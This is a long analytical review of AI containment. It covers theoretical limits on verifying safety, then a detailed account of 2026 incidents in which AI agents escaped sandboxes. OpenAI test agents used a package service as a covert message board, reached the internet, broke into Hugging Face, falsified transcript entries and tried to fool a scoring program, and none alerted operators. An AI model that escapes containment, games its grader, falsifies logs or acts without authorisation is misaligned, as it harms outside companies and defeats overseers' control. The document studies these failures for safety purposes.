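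Containment can also depend on how a program computes. Suppose two programs always give the same harmless outputs, but one of them writes a secret into its memory and erases it before answering. Anyone who can observe the memory learns the secret, so only the other program is contained. Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's outputs, so it doesn't apply to this difference. The paper concludes that the theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable, and that the question is still open.

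This is right about Rice's theorem, but it gives developers little reason to expect a universal test. The paper proves that some properties outside the theorem's scope are undecidable, such as both having a given number of states and stopping on every input. The construction behind HaltHarm also applies to leaks without using Rice's theorem. One of Lampson's borrowed programs could receive a customer's password, run *T* on *I*, and send the password to the program's owner if *T* stops. If running *T* doesn't itself reveal the password, the program leaks it exactly when *T* stops. An algorithm that could detect leaks in every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

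The paper also cites Yudkowsky's AI-box games as a reason to expect that containment is undecidable. A gatekeeper's decision to let the AI out is evidence that a particular container can fail, but it doesn't show whether an algorithm could have predicted the failure.

### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues propose building AIs that are safe from the start. They represent people's values by a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. They show that no algorithm can tell, for every AI, whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. But developers can start with a few components that provably have a desired property, and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system they build this way has the property, and they can build an unlimited number of them.

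For example, each layer of a simple neural network does a fixed number of calculations, so it always finishes. Adding another layer preserves this property, so a network with any finite number of layers also finishes. An agent that calls the network repeatedly might never finish, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps.

Harmlessness is harder to build up in this way because two instructions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Melo and colleagues don't provide a set of operations that avoids this, so they rely on a filter. After the model finishes running, the judge examines its output. If the judge rejects it, the system substitutes a dummy output that the judge is known to accept, so the result always satisfies the judge.

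The filter avoids the halting problem because the judge checks an answer that already exists, whereas Harm has to predict what a program will do. The filter is also a form of containment, since it puts an automatic reviewer on the approved channel. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is defining the judge. If the judge fails to recognise that a recipe is poisonous, their proof guarantees only that the judge approved it.

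### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about one version of a program may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses this to reply to Melo and colleagues. An exhaustive search can in principle check any one fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. But no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems, and an AGI that modifies itself might turn into any of them.

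To make this precise, give every program a number, and write φₓ for the behaviour of program *x*. Let *P* be the set of safe behaviours, and let Φ be the rule by which a system rewrites itself, so that program *x* becomes program Φ(*x*). A program keeps its status if it is safe both before and after the change, or unsafe both before and after:

φₓ is in *P* if and only if φ_Φ(*x*) is in *P*

Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program *x*, whether *x* keeps its status as safe or unsafe. The proof assumes that a program's new behaviour depends only on its old behaviour, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, while a program that never produces any output stays unsafe. Keeping the same status is then a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

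Gumbau Mezquita concludes that developers can get a lasting certificate of safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Since an AGI is supposed to keep improving itself, developers would have to give up some generality to get safety guarantees.

The theorem is sound, but this conclusion goes beyond it. Suppose "safe" means always printing a number, and each rewrite adds 2 to an even number but replaces an odd number with a letter. This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it makes some safe programs unsafe. But a program that starts by printing 0 will go on to print 2, then 4, then 6. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it always prints a number, so it is always safe. Safety may therefore be easy to prove for a particular program even if no method can decide it for every program. An AGI that was free to rewrite itself in any way would be far more complex than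 this example, so its developers would still be unwise to assume that a safety certificate for one version covers the next.

Repeated testing can't certify that a system is safe either. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence of programs in which version *t* behaves correctly on every test up to number *t* and wrongly on every test after that. Each version passes all its tests but is unsafe, however many tests there are. Such a sequence is possible, but whether a real system would ever follow one is, as Gumbau Mezquita says, an empirical question.

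Gumbau Mezquita lists boxing among the strategies that escape these results by giving something up, in this case the system's ability to affect the world. But boxing allows a proof about the container that assumes nothing about the AI, like Moon and Varshney's. Unlike a certificate for the AI, such a proof remains valid however often the AI rewrites itself, as long as the AI can't rewrite the container.

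## What happened when advanced models were run in sandboxes?

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI took control of part of their container, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The test and its one permitted connection

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each of the benchmark's 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the models without the safeguards it puts on its public products because it wanted to know the most they could do. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

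The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI also meant to isolate them from one another. Their only permitted connection was to an internal service that supplied software packages. The service could go online to fetch them, so the agents were cut off from the internet only as long as they couldn't make the service do something else.

### From a request for help to a breach

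The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the package service, asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet, and they told others how to use it.

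In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July they overloaded it so badly that it stopped working. Engineers took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw and set up a new message board.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face account credentials on the public internet and shared them with the rest. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its production systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four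 private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the intruder tampered with public models or datasets.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security warnings. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models blocked the requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

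OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by its agents, which had been back on the internet for 11 days and were now carrying out a different attack, on the company's own research network. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

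OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response in early July didn't understand how much this mattered. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This is probably the most troubling detail in OpenAI's report, because the alarm worked and staff found the right cause two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

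OpenAI already had models that read agents' written reasoning and looked for misbehaviour, but it wasn't using them on these tests. The company says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote fairly openly about their plans. But OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch the next one.

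### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first statement said the models had gone to Hugging Face to steal test solutions, but outside investigators later found a stranger motive. The investigators, two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack.

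Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit wasn't exploitable. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make this check, so the agents already had answers that would have passed and gained nothing from the attack.

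OpenAI's figures also point to the impossible tasks as a cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was so about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent with an impossible task can only give up or cheat, and OpenAI had trained this model not to give up. It had also unintentionally rewarded cheating. In one training run, an agent broke into the place where the answer to its task was stored, copied the answer and received a high reward.

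Many agents recognised that attacking a real company was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some refused to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation, though only the operators could have given it.

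OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also had to rely heavily on reading the transcripts with AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". But OpenAI's own analysis matches their findings about the impossible tasks and the mistaken belief about scoring.

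### Broken barriers and missing ones

The agents got through a real barrier to reach the internet, but almost nothing kept them from communicating with one another. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, and the agents got through by using flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. In May, the agents wrote to one another with credentials that OpenAI had given to all of them, and in July they needed only the permissions for installing packages. Wijk and colleagues understand that the service wasn't built to keep its users from communicating.

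In April, Anthropic had disclosed an escape by its model Mythos. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to break out of its sandbox, and that it did so and then emailed a researcher, which it wasn't supposed to be able to do. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) adds that the researcher was having lunch in a park at the time. Newstrends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test* cites press reports that the model built a multi-step attack to get wider internet access than the test allowed. Because Mythos was told to escape, the case is good evidence that it could defeat a working barrier, but weak evidence of what it would do unprompted.

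In the cases that Anthropic and Meta reported in the summer, by contrast, the models had instructions to hack and could reach real targets without escaping from anything. An outside company called Irregular was testing both companies' models. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that someone had left a sandbox connected to the internet during a hacking exercise, and the Claude models in it attacked the systems of three real companies. A similar mistake let a Meta model attack another company.

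Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Two of the affected companies learned of the intrusion only when Anthropic told them. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but the chance that a model will attack an outside company when it has the opportunity could be much higher, because most of the runs may have had a properly closed sandbox.

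AISI deliberately gave the models internet access in its tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents exactly what they could and couldn't do online, which AISI considers a possible cause.

In another OpenAI case, staff were using a model rather than testing it. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reported that OpenAI suspended the model because it repeatedly escaped its sandbox. The company restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews whole sequences of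 actions and can freeze a session. An anonymous employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" and that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do.

### The September escape

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped a major part of its training for two weeks and strengthened its sandboxes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also set out a new rule requiring staff who receive a serious alarm to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

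On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet, and found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The article quotes OpenAI's own report, which attributes the escape to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". The agent did far less damage than the July agents, but OpenAI had spent weeks improving the environment it escaped from.

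This time the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached staff three minutes later. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and that the run continued for two and a half hours after the alarm. Under the 30-minute rule, staff should have stopped the run within about 33 minutes of the alarm, so they were nearly two hours late.

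OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models a second time and decided not to restart the run. According to 北京商报, the training already penalised this kind of escape. The penalty evidently hadn't eliminated the behaviour, although nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often the agent would have escaped without it.

By then, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents acted on the internet without permission. Kahn reports that some incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in some incidents agents leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users. In late July, the company had said it knew of nothing else as severe or large as the Hugging Face breach.

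### What the 2016 and 2017 papers got right

Babcock and colleagues' story about *Super Mario* now looks like the best prediction in either paper. Like the AGI in the story, OpenAI's agents broke out to score better on the task they had been given. Babcock and colleagues did not predict that the agents would misunderstand the scoring and break into a company for something they didn't need.

The 2017 threat model relied on Omohundro's drives, and the evidence for them is mixed. The agents did gather credentials and access that might be useful later, which fits the drive to acquire resources. But they weren't consistently interested in preserving themselves. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, describes agents recruiting "sacrificial" volunteers to end their own runs early so that the others could learn how the scoring program responded. Axios reports that one agent was urged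 to accept "permadeath" on the grounds that this could save hundreds. Babcock and colleagues had treated the drives as an upper limit on the difficulty of containment. A group whose members will fail their own tasks to help the rest may be harder to contain than the same number of selfish agents, so this limit is less reliable than it seemed.

The incidents closely match several of the 2016 container requirements. Babcock and colleagues wanted developers to keep tests separate and remove everything left by earlier ones. OpenAI's tests shared a package service, and on 19 July agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left there and used them to regain administrator control.

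The guidelines also called for accurate logs. OpenAI's agents developed a way to falsify the record of what they had done in a run. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of which came from small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts unless the graders and monitors used a separate record. Attempts to alter the original logs failed. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scoring program and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, whereas the concern in the 2016 paper was an AGI that misleads its developers.

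The prediction that developers would create unintended connections to get around technical problems was partly right. OpenAI's connection did solve such a problem, since agents often need to install software, but it was part of the official design. OpenAI did not intend what an agent could do with the service by controlling it.

The 2017 guidelines warned that developers might switch off an alarm that sounded too often for no reason. At OpenAI, staff instead underestimated what they found when they investigated a genuine alarm in June, and took too long to act on another in September. Both failures came after the alarm had reached a person, a stage the guidelines hardly covered.

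Neither paper gave much attention to numbers. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose that each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. With 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

If the agents share a message board, one agent's escape is enough to let the rest out. A developer who tests a sandbox by running a single agent a few hundred times would probably see no escapes.

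### Three readings of the same breach

Discussing the July breach, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Booth that if OpenAI can't contain a model of this ability, it is unclear what anyone should expect with much more powerful ones.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the problem was more ordinary. Khlaaf calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and points out that an environment connected to a package service was never truly sealed. Khlaaf used to audit systems for nuclear plants, which often rely on air gaps, and says the technology industry has a very different idea of what counts as safe. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point to Gold. Ji suggested companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in directly, rather than run risky tests in the cloud.

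Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which campaigns for AI legislation, agrees that companies need stronger containers but wants people to prepare for a world where even the best practices aren't good enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

Khlaaf's argument is the most convincing about the July incident. With the packages already installed and no network connection, the same agents could have exploited every flaw they found and still not reached Hugging Face. They might have kept exchanging messages inside OpenAI, because an air gap around a whole cluster doesn't separate the agents within it. OpenAI attributed the September escape to a gap in its network restrictions, so the escape doesn't clearly support Wildeford, even though it followed a serious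 effort to improve security. It shows that a rich and recently embarrassed company still didn't achieve best practice. None of these cases tested whether best practice would be enough.

Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, took the cases less seriously. He told TechRadar that Anthropic's disclosure looked like marketing and that cheating on a task is no sign of intelligence. The second point may be true, but the models still attacked companies.

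### From these models to a superintelligence

Hobbhahn's inference from current models to stronger ones is sound if the container stays the same. If a model can escape a sandbox by finding unknown flaws, a superintelligence that is better at finding them should be able to escape it too. But the inference doesn't extend to a different kind of container. In every case whose cause the companies have explained, the model had some network path to the outside. No model crossed an air gap, and none faced an encrypted container or a channel limited to yes-or-no answers.

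The cases also can't show how often containment fails. Companies report escapes but not the many tests in which nothing happened. They may have missed some escapes, and they may not have reported every one they noticed, since no law required OpenAI to disclose even the July breach.

The successes in detection are even harder to extend to a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents wrote down their plans in fairly plain language, overloaded the service they depended on and got in one another's way. A monitor that catches such agents within 15 minutes might miss a system that hides its reasoning and causes no noticeable disruption. None of the agents tried to talk an operator into releasing them. When one suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering.

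## Is imperfect containment worth having, and will developers pay for it?

Almost nobody who writes about containment expects a container to hold a superintelligence forever. Writers disagree about what a container is worth if it will eventually fail. Its value depends mostly on whether people could recover from an escape and what they do with the time before it.

Yampolskiy sees delay as the point of containment. A container with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day will last 1,000 days on average, or almost three years. Even though it fails, it will have been worth building if researchers use that time to learn how to give the system good aims, but the delay may achieve nothing if developers use it to make the system more capable.

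In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a boxed system that only answers questions is probably safer than an unrestricted one, but still dangerous. They treat the box as one precaution among several, so it doesn't have to contain the system by itself. It can also force the system to work through a narrow channel, where resets and random checks have a chance of catching it.

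In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls capability control a temporary and auxiliary measure at best. Unless people plan to keep a system boxed forever, they will eventually have to rely on its motives. On this view, containment is useful while developers work on those motives, and as a backup in case they get them slightly wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think containment gives false comfort. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, that the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it, and that governments should therefore stop attempts to build one. If they are right, containment does more harm than good when it makes people feel safe enough to continue.

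Their argument is much weaker against boxing today's systems, because people have recovered from the escapes so far. But the worry about false comfort applies to weaker systems too. Before the July breach, OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safeguards for a test it believed was isolated.

### A reactor as a model for the box

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, combined the known ideas for boxing an AI into one design, modelled on a nuclear power plant. Engineers prevent a nuclear explosion by keeping the reactor's chain reaction steady, rather than building the reactor to withstand one. Turchin likewise proposes stopping a weaker AI from becoming a superintelligence instead of trying to contain one.

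| Level of defence | In a reactor | Around an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Uranium too dilute for a large nuclear explosion | A system with no goal of improving itself |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Rods that drop into the core when the reaction speeds up | Circuit breakers that stop the system when it turns against its operators |
| Barriers | A concrete containment building | Isolation from the internet, simulated worlds |
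| Measures outside | An exclusion zone, iodine tablets | Ways to find or disable an AI that has already escaped |

Turchin puts most of his hope in the second level. Bostrom calls the moment when a system turns against its owners a "treacherous turn". Turchin argues that a system can't start hiding its thoughts until it has decided to hide them, so a monitor could read that decision. The opportunity might last only a millisecond, and it exists only if the system's thoughts are readable. Secret self-improvement would also be harder for a boxed system, because the most effective methods involve building and testing a copy of itself, and the extra computation would be visible from outside.

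OpenAI's agents left their plans readable for weeks, but the monitors weren't reading them during those tests, and staff who saw warning signs let the run continue.

Turchin expects much less from the third level, estimating that a box might have a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI. He also repeats Yudkowsky's point that developers who actually need the box have probably already failed.

The design also depends on a safe operating level, at which the AI is useful but can't break out. Turchin guesses that this is about the ability of ten people working together, an "intuitive bet" based on how many people a boss typically manages in a small organisation. He estimates that a system equal to more than a thousand people could defeat most of the defences. Nobody has an instrument that can measure an AI's ability as a number of people, the way reactor operators can measure a reaction. A single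 number could also mislead, because a model might be worse than ten people at most things and better than a thousand at finding software flaws.

The comparison with a reactor has other limits. Turchin notes that radioactive contamination weakens with distance and time, whereas an escaped AI could grow as it gained resources. Unlike uranium, an AI could also search for weaknesses in its containment. The design suits a single program on one computer, not a distributed swarm. The roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages before and during the July breach were much closer to a swarm.

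Turchin's estimate of how well the full design would work is hard to accept. If 30 independent measures each fail 90% of the time, the chance that all of them fail is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

So 30 measures that hardly ever work would together stop the AI about 96% of the time. That figure holds only if they fail independently, and they could easily share a weakness, as layers of sandboxing can. Turchin acknowledges this objection, which Yudkowsky had made about similar calculations, and doesn't expect the design to hold a superintelligence. Even if the 4.2% chance of escape were right, it would be far too high for regular use. If it applied to each use, the chance of an escape would reach 50% after 16 uses.

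### How the risk grows with use

If a system has a probability *p* of escaping in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 1 in 1,000 chance and 1,000 runs, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance of escape per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Almost certain |
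| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

Turchin therefore recommends using a powerful system as few times as possible. If people ask an oracle only 1,000 questions, and each carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, there is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong. They could also get more from each question. For example, instead of asking repeatedly about possible drugs, they could ask once for a simpler program that searches for drugs, and then run that program as often as they like. But the program would be a long and complicated answer from a system they don't trust, and they would have to check it before running it.

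AI companies use their models on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet without permission. If each transcript were one use and every use were equally risky, the risk per use would have to be below about 1 in 4.6 billion to keep the chance of at least one escape under 10%.

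The search confirmed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, one more than Anthropic had found in its first review. The additional incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, among transcripts that the first review had missed.

These incidents also show that the formula is wrong to treat each run as an independent risk, because runs often share a fault. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Correcting the configuration would protect every later run, whereas running such a test half as often would leave the fault in place. Limiting use makes most sense against the risks that remain after someone has checked the container.

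### Limiting access instead of intelligence

Turchin wants to cap how capable the system becomes. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that limits on what a system can do and what it knows matter more. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, represents a system's effect on the world as

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

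where *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions the system is able and allowed to take. Each has a score from 0 to 1. The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers following known procedures, and the third covers the harm that even a foolish system could do with enough power.

When intelligence, knowledge and control all score 1, the total is 3. Reducing intelligence alone to 0.1 lowers the total to 2.1, while the same reduction lowers it to 1.2 for knowledge and 0.3 for control. Control matters most because it appears in every term. But Luuk chose the formula to fit certain assumptions, including that a system unable to act or communicate has almost no effect on the world, so the ranking follows from those assumptions and isn't separate evidence for them.

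The case for limiting an AI's knowledge is based on its need for experiments. Luuk argues that Archimedes, though brilliant, couldn't have discovered relativity because he lacked the mathematics and observations that Einstein had. A superintelligence would likewise have to wait for experiments to show which of its ideas were true, and thinking faster would not speed up a chemical reaction.

Luuk tested the argument in a simulation. An agent searches a pool of hypotheses, most of them worthless, for those that improve its abilities. An agent with intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. Every test takes the same time for every agent. If a fraction *r* of the pool is useful, the chance of a useful pick is

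β + (1 − β)*r*

A "superintelligent" agent has a β of 0.9 and a "regular" agent has a β of 0.1. When almost nothing in the pool is useful, *r* is close to 0, so the superintelligent agent finds useful hypotheses about nine times as fast (0.9/0.1). In a fixed pool, its advantage can't exceed that.

Luuk ran six scenarios, with five levels of intelligence and 100 repetitions of each. In a digital setting with no restrictions, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the regular one. Luuk then added ten checkpoints, each with a wait 20 times as long as an ordinary test, and the advantage fell to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent's advantage over one that chose almost entirely at random fell from 77.2 to 18 times. In a physical setting, where every test took 100 times as long and the checkpoints were shorter relative to the tests, that advantage fell from 82.4 to 42.8 times.

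Luuk concludes that checkpoints hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately. Checkpoints do reduce such an agent's relative speed advantage, but this is partly because any fixed delay would. If one person finishes a job in 1 hour and another takes 9, adding a 10-hour wait for both changes the times to 11 and 19 hours. The faster person goes from being 9 times as fast to 1.7 times as fast, though both have lost the same 10 hours.

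A more serious limitation for containment is that agents in the simulation cannot get round a checkpoint. They can only wait for authorisation or leave that hypothesis until later. The simulation shows what checkpoints would achieve if they held, but the disagreement about superintelligence is largely about whether they would hold. Luuk accepts that restricting control is futile if every complex system has a flaw that leads to critical powers and a superintelligence will always find it. The reply is that the superintelligence would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do so depends on the system.

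Luuk also says that the simulation "is not an empirical model of deployed AI systems". It leaves out races between developers, and it doesn't allow an agent to discover new knowledge by reasoning alone or to invent faster experiments.

The argument is most convincing for physical work, such as making a new material. Luuk concedes that it is weaker in purely digital settings, where tests can take almost no time. OpenAI's agents, for example, were not held up by any slow experiment in July. Luuk proposes adding physical steps to digital systems, such as hardware keys or approval by several people for critical actions. Limiting knowledge looks less promising, because developers already train language models on much of what people have written.

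### From sealed prototypes to connected agents

The 2017 guidelines were written for a laboratory prototype that its developers could disconnect from the internet. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Many AI products now search the web, run code and act in other programs on a user's behalf. Developers also use their newest models internally to write software and help build the next models. An agent can't book travel or repair a company's website if it is isolated from other computers.

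Some researchers now study how to safely get useful work out of models they don't trust, even if those models try to undermine the safeguards.

Babcock and colleagues predicted that competition would rule out heavy containment because any developer that adopted it would fall behind. They have been right about the outcome so far, since no leading developer is known to run its main models under encryption or restrict them to a few yes-or-no answers.

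It is harder to show that competition is the reason. A company with no rivals would also struggle to sell a model that could only answer yes or no, and encryption would make training impractically slow for anyone. Developers also don't regard their current models as the superintelligences for which the guidelines reserved heavy containment. A proper test of the prediction would need a developer that believed its model was too dangerous for lighter containment and had a competitor close behind.

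Companies in a race have accepted some setbacks. For example, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the July breach and later moved to offline environments. But a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than a permanent handicap, and both measures followed public embarrassment.

Turchin expected that a full containment system would take hundreds or even thousands of people years and billions of dollars to build, and might be obsolete as soon as it was finished. The money would now be a small part of what the largest AI companies spend. Lost time and usefulness are probably bigger drawbacks. Turchin thought a very effectively isolated AI would be good for little except abstract mathematics, and warned that careful boxing would give an advantage to less careful projects.

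The guidelines treated this mainly as a burden on researchers, but for a commercial product the burden continues after release. Customers want an agent that can reach more of their files and asks for permission less often. Luuk expects commercial pressure to give agents wider powers and to remove approval steps that slow things down. A company might therefore build a good container and then gradually loosen its restrictions.

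### Rules that would make everyone pay

If every developer had to meet the same standard, a careful company would not fall behind by meeting it. Existing laws don't achieve this. Booth reported in July that no law governed the security of models that companies use internally.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. According to Booth, the duty applies only to an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or damage property worth over $1 billion. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, said companies would report only "the most grievous incidents". Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the July breach, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the bill.

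The high threshold is a particular problem for containment because near misses are the best source of information. An escape that hurts nobody can still reveal a flaw that other companies share. Airlines and aircraft makers learn from minor faults as well as crashes, but if an AI developer keeps a harmless escape secret, its competitors have to discover the same flaw themselves.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments from September 2026, goes further in some respects. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could catch errors like the one that left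 Claude connected to the internet. But the accord is voluntary, and an agreement among six American companies doesn't remove the pressure from developers elsewhere.

Research agendas have also changed. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of research priorities agreed by scientists from many countries, included finding ways to keep highly secure systems safe from internal and external threats. The 2026 edition discusses sandboxing mainly as a way to limit what agents can do, and its research goals include mathematical proofs about containment software. It also makes society's ability to withstand AI failures a separate priority, because efforts at prevention have left gaps. This is close to Turchin's fourth level of defence, which consists of preparations for a system that has already escaped.

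The 2026 edition adds that companies could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, better containment research won't help much unless companies also have stronger reasons to use the methods they already have.

### What containment adds today

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that the models probably aren't very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that its safeguards, including sandboxing, would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

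Anthropic is less confident in the safeguards where they would matter most. It considers them "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from a model with hidden misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to hold this kind of model.

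Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

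The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

If they are right, Anthropic's models haven't caused a catastrophe mainly because they weren't capable enough, and containment has done fairly little to prevent one. At present, containment is most clearly useful for preventing smaller harms. A properly closed sandbox would probably have prevented all four of the break-ins by Claude models, and the stored transcripts let Anthropic find the fourth seven months later and notify those affected.

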